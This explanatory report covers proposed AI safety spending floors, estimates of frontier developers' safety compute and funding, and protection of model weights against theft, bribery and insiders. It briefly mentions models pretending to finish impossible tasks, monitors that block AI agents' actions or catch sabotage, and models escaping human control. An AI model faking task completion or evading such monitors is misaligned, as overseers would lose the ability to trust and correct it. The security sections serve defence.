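# Required Spending on AI Safety and Security, and the Funding Gap for Alignment and Guardrail Research

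## What would it mean to require spending on AI safety and security?

A few companies, known as frontier developers, make the most capable AI models. They make a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, a process called training. The result is a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Training, testing and running models take computing power, or compute, which developers measure in chip-hours or money.

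Most of that compute goes into making models more powerful and serving customers, and a much smaller part goes into keeping the models from doing harm. Some researchers and campaigners think governments should not leave that division to the companies. One remedy they propose is a spending floor, which would require developers to put at least a stated share of their money or compute into safety or security. To write such a rule into law, a government would have to decide what counts as safety or security and what total the share is measured against.

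### Where the compute goes

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) presents illustrative accounts for a hypothetical developer with 100 units of compute, as a template for what real companies might one day publish.

| Use | Units | What the chips are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | Answering questions, writing code and doing other paid work |
| Serving customers, with the results reused | 2 | The same work, except that the conversations help to train later models |
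| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | Checking for misuse |
| Capability research | 64 | Trying out new methods and data, and training stronger models |
| Other research | 4 | Research that does little or nothing for capability, chiefly safety work |
| Idle | 7 | Spare chips, downtime, and new racks not yet in use |

The reused conversations are unusual because they give customers answers and also give the firm training material. Dean and Larsen therefore add those 2 units to the 64, for a total capability effort of 66.

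In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a mathematical model of the same problem, the economist Li Gan uses a simpler split, with 50 units for capability research, 45 for customers, 5 for safety research and none idle. Gan's example differs widely from Dean and Larsen's in how much goes to customers, but only slightly in how much goes to safety. Both are fairly close to the one real figure available, Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In Dean and Larsen's firm, safety gets 4 of the 68 research units, which is also about 6 percent.

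The division is contentious because the chips are largely interchangeable. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". A unit that moves into safety research therefore stops serving customers or advancing the next model. The 7 idle units offer little extra capacity, because a firm keeps spare chips to replace ones that fail and cannot run experiments on racks it has yet to switch on.

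Until recently, outsiders could only guess at such splits. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public could track inside AI companies, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### What counts as safety, and what counts as security

Alignment research is work on making a model's own goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. For example, a team might train two copies of a model on different kinds of feedback, give both impossible programming tasks, and see which copy more often pretends to have finished them.

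Guardrails are measures around or inside a model that stop harmful use or behaviour. The 4 units of safeguard classifiers in the table are an example. A safeguard classifier is a second, smaller model that screens users' requests and blocks harmful ones, such as a request for help growing a dangerous virus. Training a model to refuse such requests is also a guardrail. Alignment research and guardrails together make up internal safety, which is protection against harm from the model's own behaviour or from how people use it.

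External security protects the models and the company's systems against hackers, thieves, spies and bribed or coerced staff. For example, a company can set up its computers so that no single employee can copy the model weights. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that some of the gravest security risks have nothing to do with the features of any model. Its examples include a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, so that a foreign adversary steals it, and one that fails to vet new staff and hires a saboteur.

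The table does not include external security. Spending on it goes far more to salaries, locks, background checks and hardware than to chip-hours, so a floor that counts only compute would miss most of it. The security part of a spending rule therefore has to be set in money.

Internal safety work is also hard to classify, because the same work often serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions is one example. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) sets out four steps towards AI systems whose motives people could rely on. In the first, the developer gets the system to follow instructions in situations where it has no real opportunity to go rogue. On that view, instruction training is alignment research. It also turns a raw text predictor into a product people will pay for, so a company with no interest in safety would do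 it anyway.

Under Dean and Larsen's rule, compute that has any positive effect on capability counts as capability compute, even if it also improves safety, so instruction training would be among the 64 units. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, give the reasoning behind this sort of rule. Companies will relabel their work if they benefit from it, and counting a harmless project as capability research does much less damage than counting real capability research as harmless. They note that the most tamper-proof definition would treat everything an AI company does as capability work. They prefer a narrower one, partly because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety. They also don't worry much about activities that take little compute, since misclassifying them hardly changes the total.

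Both pairs of writers want to limit capability research, whereas a spending floor would require a minimum amount of safety work. The blunt rule would still help, since a company could not fill its safety quota with product work. But it has a drawback that matters more for a floor than for a limit. Safety work often makes models more powerful as well as safer, and under the blunt rule such work earns no credit. A manager with a quota to fill would therefore favour projects with no commercial value, even where a mixed project would do more for safety. That is probably less harmful than letting a company count its instruction training as a contribution to public safety.

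Testing is also hard to classify. When a team checks whether a new model can break into computer networks, the firm learns which guardrails it needs, and its capability researchers learn how well their latest method is working. An accountant could also justify labeling some activities as either safety or security. For example, software that monitors the firm's own AI agents for signs of sabotage is a guardrail against the agents, but it might also catch a bribed engineer who is using one of them to access the model's weights.

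### Three kinds of duty

A government that wants better protection can require a company to spend on it (in legal terms, an input duty), require a particular result (a standard), or make the company pay when things go wrong (liability). The firm with 100 units would have quite different obligations under each.

An input duty sets how much a firm must put into safety. Suppose the law says 10 percent must go to safety. If that means 10 percent of all compute, and only safety research counts, the firm has 4 units and needs 10, so it must move 6. If the safeguard classifiers count too, it already has 8 and must move 2. If the law means 10 percent of research compute, the base is 68 units, the target is 6.8, and the firm must move 2.8. All three readings are reasonable, but the strictest requires the firm to move three times as much compute as the most lenient. The choice of base matters even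 more when the required share is larger. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. In this example, a third would be about 23 units if the base is research compute and 33 if it is all compute.

The amount a fixed percentage requires also changes with a developer's resources. In Gan's scenario, a developer's stock of compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent provides twice as much compute for safety research half a year later. But the firm meets the requirement once it has allocated that compute, whether or not the research is any good.

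A standard sets the result a firm must achieve and leaves the firm to work out how much to spend. The law might require that hired attackers get instructions for growing a virus out of the model in at most one of 10,000 attempts. The firm might meet that standard with the 4 units it already spends on classifiers, or it might need 15. If no amount is enough, it has to hold the model back.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, published a detailed scheme of this type in August 2026. Under *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, each developer would publish a safety framework stating which risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows danger. The federal government would set minimum standards for those frameworks and send examiners to check whether developers meet them. Each framework would have to explain how the firm tests for each risk, why those tests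 suffice, what results require it to act, and when it tells the authorities. If people dispute whether a protective measure is good enough, ARI says the firm should halt until they settle the matter.

That scheme does not set a required sum or share, but it could still become expensive. The regulator can raise the minimum when one developer demonstrates stronger protection, and can never lower it, so the example firm's bill would depend partly on how well its rivals do. A standard also doesn't automatically cover every risk. ARI lists five risk areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; offensive hacking ability; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and models that escape human control. It does not list theft of model weights as a separate area.

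Liability does not set a spending amount or specific safety measures in advance. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined a form of liability with a requirement for safety plans. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer failed to do so and such a harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

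Under a rule like that, the example firm doesn't have to move any compute to safety, but it has to bet on whether doing so would pay off. Suppose a unit of compute costs $30 million a year, and the firm is considering 4 more units for safety, at $120 million. If it expects to pay $500 million after a disaster, the extra spending pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 24 percentage points. If the damages would be $50 billion, a cut of about a quarter of one percentage point is enough. The decision therefore depends heavily on the firm's own guesses about risk. It also depends on what the firm thinks a court will consider reasonable, because the 4 units may be worth funding simply as evidence of care.

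The duties can coexist. ARI's blueprint says that meeting the federal standards would not give a developer immunity from lawsuits, and a legislature could add a spending floor to either the standards or liability. With a floor, the firm knows how much it has to spend, but the public does not know how much protection it is getting. Under a standard, the public has a better idea of its protection, provided that examiners can measure it, but the firm is less sure what compliance will cost.

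### Which companies a rule would cover

Proposals for such duties usually cover only the largest developers, and none would cover every business that uses AI. ARI's proposal covers a developer only if it meets two criteria.

One part of the test is that the developer must have trained, or begun to train, a single model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. A chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would need close to 8,000 years to reach that number, and 10,000 such chips working together would need more than nine months. A run still in progress counts if the developer intends it to reach that size, so a company can come under the rules before its model exists. Only compute used for training counts, not compute used to answer customers.

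The other part concerns the company, which must have spent at least $100 million in the past year on training all its AI models combined. Senate Bill 1047 used the same 10^26 figure but required the individual model to cost over $100 million in compute. ARI's spending test excludes costs other than training, such as the cost of serving customers. A firm that trained ten modest models at $15 million each would pass the spending test but fail the compute test, so the rules would not apply to it.

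The leading companies clearly meet both parts of the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in a year on training its models, about forty times the threshold. Other probable candidates include the rest of the five top developers whose compute is estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

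According to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first threshold in force based on training operations came with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, and the European Union provided for another in its AI Act of 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such thresholds are a poor foundation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Such models are strong partly because of the time they spend working on each question, which a count of training operations leaves out. It is also disputable whether the count should include work repeated after a training run crashes, or the compute used to produce artificial training data.

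Their alternative looks only at the company. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would cover a rich company whose models are small, but not a company that trains one very large model on a budget of $300 million, which ARI's test would cover. ARI accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy, and wants the regulator to revise the figure on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

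A monetary trigger has a practical advantage for a spending floor. The regulator would already need the developer's research accounts to calculate the required share, and could use the same accounts to check whether the developer had met the trigger.

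## How much is spent on alignment and guardrails compared with AI development?

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how much they spend on safety in total. The public evidence consists of one company's estimate for one week, some financial accounts, grant announcements, and rough staff counts. Estimates of the ratio of AI development to AI safety range from about 100:1 to 10,000:1, largely because they draw on different parts of this evidence.

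### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks compute because compute is the main input to AI work, so its allocation shows what a developer is focusing on and how that changes.

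Safety research accounted for 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. That figure excludes compute for serving customers, so safety research took a smaller share of the company's total compute.

Anthropic arrived at 6 percent by sorting its research workloads into safety and everything else. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic did not count projects that advance both safety and capability as safety. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, and it calls the result conservative for both reasons.

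Either omission could be large. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical firm, adding the classifiers to both the safety total and the base would raise safety's share from about 6 percent to 11 percent. The effect of mixed projects is unknown. If they used a tenth of Anthropic's research compute and an accountant credited half of that to safety, that alone would also raise the share to 11 percent.

Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher who designs a test for deception and reads the answers may need a handful of chips for an afternoon, while a colleague training the next model can use a data centre for months. A company could therefore assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still devote only 6 percent of its compute to it. This is a fair point about what the compute share measures, but it doesn't settle whether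 Anthropic's safety researchers have all the compute they could use.

A single week may also be unrepresentative, because large training runs can make a developer's compute use vary from week to week. If a developer uses 100 units of research compute one week, 6 of them for safety, the safety share is 6 percent. If a large training run then ends and its chips sit idle, total use might fall to 60 units the next week. The safety share would rise to 10 percent even though the safety team used the same amount of compute. The safety share in Anthropic's July week could have been unusually high or low.

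Press accounts agree on the 6 percent figure but disagree about what a second number in the same release, about 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carried out. EconoTimes reports it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research on any subject. The number is relevant to safety spending only if IT之家 is right, in which case safety's share of the research done by Anthropic's AI systems is twice its share of the company's research overall.

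### What 6 percent might be worth in money

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion into dollars. In October 2026 the company filed for a stock-market listing and reported compute and infrastructure expense of $5.56 billion for the second quarter of the year. This is close to the figure in press reports cited by Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, which said Anthropic's compute spending would double from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. At least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half went to uses other than serving paying customers, a figure that Gan also uses.

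If all of that 73 percent were research, and safety received 6 percent of it, the sum for the quarter would be:

$5.56 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $0.24 billion

That is about $240 million a quarter, or a little under $1 billion a year at the same pace.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that all compute not used for paying customers goes to research. Anthropic also serves free users, runs its models for its own staff, and presumably has some idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 68 of the 79 units of compute not used for customers go to research. With that proportion, the quarterly sum falls to $210 million. If only half of the non-customer compute went to research, it would be about $120 million.

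The 73 percent is a minimum, and a higher percentage would raise the sum. At 85 percent, it would be $280 million. The three figures also cover different periods. The expense is for April to June, the 73 percent is for January to June, and the 6 percent is for a week in July. Even a few weeks' difference matters because the company's compute bill can double from one quarter to the next.

The calculation also assumes that every chip-hour costs the same. Epoch AI describes a deal under which Anthropic rents one whole data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, possibly at well above the usual price. If safety researchers mostly use older or cheaper chips than those, their 6 percent of the compute accounts for less than 6 percent of the compute spending.

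With those cautions, a reasonable estimate is that Anthropic spends roughly $100 million to $300 million a quarter on compute purely for safety research. This excludes salaries, classifiers and mixed projects, so the company's total spending on alignment and guardrails could be a good deal higher.

Anthropic's spending on safety compute is modest relative to its cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. If the first quarter's compute bill was about $3 billion, the same calculation gives about $375 million of safety compute over the half-year, or about a tenth of the cash flow.

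### The other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have not published an equivalent share. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of them uses, but its estimates combine research, training and serving customers, and do not separate out safety.

OpenAI's total is the best documented. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. Pure safety research would receive about $2.2 billion for the year if OpenAI divided its compute as Anthropic seems to, but there is little reason to assume that it does. ChatGPT has an enormous number of users who pay nothing, and a lot of OpenAI's compute could go to serving them rather than to paying customers or research. The share that goes to safety research is unknown, and each percentage point of OpenAI's compute is worth $500 million.

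Outsiders don't have a good estimate of how much Google and Meta spend on frontier AI. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with other internal uses. Third-party estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's best guess, which it calls a first pass, is that each company's frontier lab uses roughly half of the company's compute. Dividing safety spending by all of Google's or Meta's AI spending would make the safety share look far too low, because much of that AI spending is unrelated to frontier models.

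Without accounts of spending, some people count publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the share of AI companies' published research that concerns safety, and finds a marked downward trend at Anthropic. It also suggests that the share of safety work inside the company may have stayed the same while the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, began to publish more. Companies choose what to release, and they may benefit more from keeping a new training method secret than from withholding a paper on alignment. Publication counts are therefore only weak evidence about spending.

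### Philanthropic, government and company grants

Researchers at universities and nonprofit groups also work on alignment and guardrails, with much smaller budgets. Their largest long-standing backer is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $7 million that year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, spent about $5 million, but about 40 percent of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Excluding this overlap, the three gave about $83 million.

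Total AI safety funding for 2022 is still uncertain. It comes to $115 million if it includes the roughly $32 million that the FTX Future Fund awarded to AI safety projects between February and August. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund then went bankrupt, and it isn't clear how much of that money the grantees received.

Funding has almost certainly grown since 2022. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, won more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is over a third of what the three funds gave to the entire field in 2022, but commitments can cover several years, so they aren't directly comparable to annual spending. The group is using the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, set up a governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more events. An estimate of spending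 on alignment and guardrail research alone would have to exclude some of that.

Adding what funders gave to what research groups received counts the same grants twice. FAR.AI's backers, for example, include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Their grants to FAR.AI would appear in both figures.

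Governments spend less on AI safety than their public statements about AI might suggest. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The US Congress provided up to $10 million in the 2024 budget for a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of the work at both bodies is testing models, which helps developers improve their guardrails but isn't alignment research in the narrow sense. The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, planned $20 million of AI safety grants over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

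University spending is the hardest to estimate. Plausible estimates for 2023 range from about $220,000 to $64 million. The low estimate includes only academics with ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the early funding. The high estimate also includes academics outside that movement, many of whom study related problems such as how to make AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

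AI companies also fund outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. OpenAI announced a separate $10 million for alignment grants two months later. These sums can support many doctoral students but are tiny beside the companies' own budgets. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $10 million about every four hours.

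### How many people work on it

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people.

Older figures for individual companies are more specific, but they are also guesses. In 2023, Google DeepMind had about 1,700 employees and OpenAI about 1,300, and each probably had between 5 and 20 people working on the risks from advanced AI. Anthropic had 164 employees, of whom perhaps 10 to 40 did such work. So safety staff made up around 1 percent of the two larger companies and between 6 and 24 percent of Anthropic.

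Multiplying headcount by the cost per employee gives an estimate of staff spending. A common rule of thumb is that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary, once taxes, benefits, offices and equipment are included. For OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, that came to around $600,000 a year per employee. At this rate, 400 safety researchers would cost $240 million a year, about the same as the estimate above for Anthropic's safety compute in a single quarter. Pay has risen steeply since 2023, but even at $2 million each, they would cost $800 million a year, which is less than a year of safety compute at one company under the more generous assumptions. Compute may therefore now be the largest cost of safety research, even if that research uses little compute compared with frontier training. If so, estimates that multiply staff by salary, as most of the older ones do, miss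 more than half of the spending.

A newer problem with headcounts is that AI systems now do much of the work. IT之家 reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. On a scale borrowed from Epoch AI, "led" means that the AI carries out most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A safety or capability researcher with a team of such agents may get through far more than one researcher's work.

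Guardrails show the change most clearly. Anthropic runs monitors that check its own agents' actions before they happen and block dangerous ones. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the monitors had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Other monitors review completed actions and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, of which only the 50 or so most serious go to a human reviewer. A count of staff would record this system as part-time work for a few people, but most of its cost is compute. If Anthropic classes the monitors with its safety classifiers, the 6 percent excludes that compute as well.

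### Where 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 come from

The figures so far are enough to calculate the full range of ratios. In each comparison, the larger number is for AI development and the smaller is for safety.

| Comparison | Development side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research compute, one week of July 2026 | 94 percent | 6 percent | 16 to 1 |
| Anthropic's total compute expense, second quarter of 2026 | $5.56 billion | About $0.24 billion | 23 to 1 |
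| OpenAI's staff, 2023 | About 1,270 employees | 5 to 20 people | 60 to 250 to 1 |
| World AI capital spending in 2026 against one company's safety compute | About $1 trillion a year | About $1 billion a year | 1,000 to 1 |
| World AI capital spending in 2026 against three philanthropic funds in 2022 | About $1 trillion a year | $83 million a year | 12,000 to 1 |

If OpenAI had 12 or 13 safety researchers in 2023, the middle of the range, its ratio of total staff to safety researchers was about 100 to 1. Total staff includes lawyers, sales staff and everyone else on the payroll, so the ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers would have been lower. The figure is also three years out of date, and the ratio at Anthropic in the same year was between 4 and 16 to 1.

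The ratio of AI development spending to safety spending could be 100 to 1 at a particular company today. OpenAI would have that ratio if it spent $500 million of its $50 billion compute budget on safety. For the industry's capital spending to be 100 times its safety spending, it would have to spend $10 billion a year on safety, and there is no public evidence of spending near that level.

Comparisons that put AI spending at thousands of times safety spending rely on worldwide capital spending on data centres, chips and related equipment. Epoch AI expects this spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world economy. The large technology firms account for much of it, and those leading the construction spend most of their operating profits on it. This total is far too broad a measure of AI development. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with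 the most compute had access to less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent. The rest goes to smaller developers and other uses, including recommender systems and models for images, biology and robotics. The five also use part of their share to serve customers.

Capital spending also differs from a research budget because a data centre built this year will be used for several years, while a research grant pays salaries only for the length of the grant. Adding developers' compute bills to the total can count the same spending twice. For example, the data centre that Anthropic rents from xAI appears once as xAI's investment and again as Anthropic's rent.

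The 10,000 to 1 ratio compares this very broad figure with a very narrow one, philanthropic grants. Grants leave out everything that the companies spend themselves, which the calculation for Anthropic suggests is now far more than outsiders give. The version in the table also compares a 2026 figure with grants from 2022, and using current grants would lower the ratio. If outside funders now gave $300 million a year, which is a guess, it would be about 3,300 to 1. The comparison fairly describes how little independent money there is for safety work on a technology that attracts a trillion dollars a year. But as a claim about how AI companies divide their budgets, it is wrong by a factor of several hundred in the only case anyone can check.

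The 16 to 1 ratio is the most useful for setting a spending floor, because it compares safety with other research inside the same company, over the same week and in the same unit. But it comes from Anthropic, which advertises its concern for safety, and nobody independent has yet examined the accounts behind it (a later section considers whether an outsider could). Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and says that comparisons between developers would need a common method. The ratio at other developers could well be worse, perhaps much worse. If OpenAI or Meta gave safety 1 percent of research compute, its ratio would be 99 to 1, close to the lowest of the ratios in circulation.

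### Why venture funding measures something else

Totals for AI safety funding sometimes include investment in start-ups that mention safety in their descriptions, which can inflate the totals enormously. The best example is Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 with safety as a central purpose and had raised $1.5 billion by mid-2023. Its safety team at the time probably cost between $6 million and $32 million a year, and most of the investment was for training and selling competitive models. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion. Counting that sum as safety funding would make it appear that there was no shortage.

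Smaller start-ups raise the same difficulty to a lesser degree. One might sell software that stops a bank's chatbot from revealing account details, a guardrail that the bank would buy anyway. Another might fund alignment research by selling an unrelated product. Investors expect a return, so their money tends to go where customers will pay, and research that mostly benefits the public is hard to sell. A company also receives the money from a funding round at once but may spend it over many years, or never. Anthropic, for example, still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

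## What does protecting a model from hackers, thieves and bribery involve?

Most of the spending counted so far goes to internal safety. External security is a separate cost that depends on what a developer could lose and who might try to take it.

A developer can lose control of a model in three ways. Someone can copy the weights, or use the model without permission while it stays on the developer's machines. Someone can also collect large numbers of the model's answers and train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation.

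Copying the weights is the worst of these, because the developer can't undo it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense. They need only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which they might be able to work out from the weights. They can then use the model without monitoring or restrictions.

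Unauthorised use is easier to stop. Someone who steals an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to the model, can do harm for as long as the key works. But the developer can cancel the key and, if it kept records, see what the thief asked for.

Imitation falls in between, because the new model is usually an imperfect copy, but the developer has no control over it and it may have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its guardrails. Anthropic calls distillation an attack when someone evades its controls, such as regional bans, to systematically collect answers for training. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's account of the report, the company counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that make the imitating model clearly better at coding, hacking or biology.

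### Why bribery needs no break-in

Some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs. If someone bribes or threatens one of them, that employee can copy the weights or let an outsider use the model through their account. Nobody has to get past a password or firewall, because the employee already has access. A contractor without access to the weights may still hold a key to an unreleased model, which is enough for unauthorised use. Imitation usually doesn't require an insider, since anyone with enough customer accounts can collect the model's answers.

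RAND groups bribery with extortion, planting a spy among job candidates, pressuring the organisation itself, and misusing approved access. Money matters less in some of these than in others. A very highly paid researcher might be expensive to bribe, but threatening their family costs the attacker little. A contractor who rates a model's answers for a modest wage would presumably be cheaper to bribe.

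Experts agree that insiders are a serious risk, but they are less certain how easily attackers could recruit them. RAND's interviewees gave widely varying estimates for this class of attack in 2024. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) rated it highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, but that study was about stealing the methods used to build models. Its ratings may overstate how easy it would be to get a model's weights through an insider, because a researcher can give away a method in conversation, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes.

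### RAND's classes of attack

RAND's study is the common reference for this subject. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine classes. Most of these methods have already worked against other kinds of organisation.

| Class of attack | What it covers |
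|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software flaws, including flaws the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | Stealing or guessing passwords, or tricking staff into revealing them |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting weaknesses in the system that decides who gets in |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a badly protected second copy, or a setting someone got wrong |
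| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, or imitating a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, picking up signals that equipment leaks, or reaching isolated networks |
| Physical access | Anything from sneaking into a building to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | Tampering with equipment or code the developer buys, or going through its vendors |
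| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion and planted employees |

A developer has to defend against all nine, because strength against one doesn't make up for weakness against another. It could meet a minimum security spending requirement by buying better software and still lose the weights to a bribed administrator.

### The five security levels

RAND also defines five security levels, each named for the kind of attacker it should stop. The attacker descriptions below come from the version Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce. The budgets are what the attacker, not the defender, spends on a single operation.

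| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
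| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support |

Level 3 is the first level to address insiders. A company at level 2 can have good passwords, prompt software updates and guarded data centres but little protection against a disgruntled employee. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

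The budgets can understate what states can do, because a state that has already spent years finding flaws in common software can use those flaws against an AI company at little extra cost. The standard is also looser for level 5. Systems at levels 1 to 4 should "likely" stop their attackers, while a level 5 system meets the standard if someone could plausibly claim that it stops most of its attackers.

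RAND's experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require, but disagreed sharply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND describes the levels as a rough tool for calibration, not a compliance regime. A law requiring "level 4" would therefore need a much more precise definition than RAND's.

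### The main defences

The most direct protection against bribery is to give fewer people access to the weights. At level 3, even authorised staff work through software that lets them run or study the model but not copy it freely. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better software narrows the disagreement, because researchers who can run experiments on a model may never need direct access to its weights.

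Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions makes bribery harder, because an attacker has to corrupt both and either might report the attempt. This costs little compared with a new data centre, but it slows work down, and it fails if the second person approves everything out of habit.

Vetting is meant to identify people who are vulnerable to pressure or joined under false pretences. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of staff. Checks range from basic screening to interviews with the employee and their references, and people with access to the most sensitive material would accept closer monitoring and restrictions after they leave. Only top-tier staff could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not enter alone. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government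 help.

Logging lets a company notice a theft and find out who was involved. RAND expects companies to log every sensitive interaction with the weights from level 2, to add automatic searches for unusual behaviour at level 3, and to protect the logs in hardware at level 4 so that an intruder can't erase them. Logging costs money and also reduces customers' privacy. Some customers had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, but rud.is reports that the company is moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some attacks show up only across many requests.

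Isolated hardware limits what a thief can take even after getting in. Model weights are large, so capping outgoing traffic slows their theft. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in just over three minutes. If the hardware caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second, the same copy takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. That cap would still let out roughly 200 answers of 750 words every second, which could be plenty for a research team but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them both ineffective and damaging to legitimate work.

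At security level 5, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. Thiergart and colleagues would put the machines that handle weights in enclaves, each inside a single building and running only approved code. Staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This restriction could prevent developers from training one model across several distant data centres, or at least force them to do it very differently.

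Chips can also protect weights while the model is running, through an approach called confidential computing. The chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this as a next step. But the chips aren't fully ready. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of the protection, and that commercial designs don't try to stop physical attacks.

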